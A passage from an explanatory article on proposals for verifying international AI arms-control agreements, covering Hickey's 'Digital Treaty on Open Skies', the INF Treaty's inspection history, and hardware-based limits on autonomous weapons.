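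Hickey also suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after an agreement that let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Countries would test each other's models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or carrying out cyberattacks, without seeing how the models were built. Allies could begin with models that are already public. A rival's military models would be much harder to check, since the rival could submit one model for testing and use another.

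Limits on weapons would be easier to inspect than limits on software. Hickey's example is the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could count the missiles, read their serial numbers and watch crews destroy them. An AI treaty might similarly restrict which drones or missiles states may combine with AI. But even a limit on hardware can depend on something inspectors cannot see, such as a missile's range. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile with a banned range. Russia displayed the missile and said its range was 480 kilometres, but nobody could confirm or refute that by looking at it.

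Hickey acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, because its owner could change the software after they left. A more practical rule would limit the number or type of weapons, whatever software they ran. Such a rule could restrain swarms of autonomous drones, but it would not have covered Maven, which helped direct weapons the United States already had.
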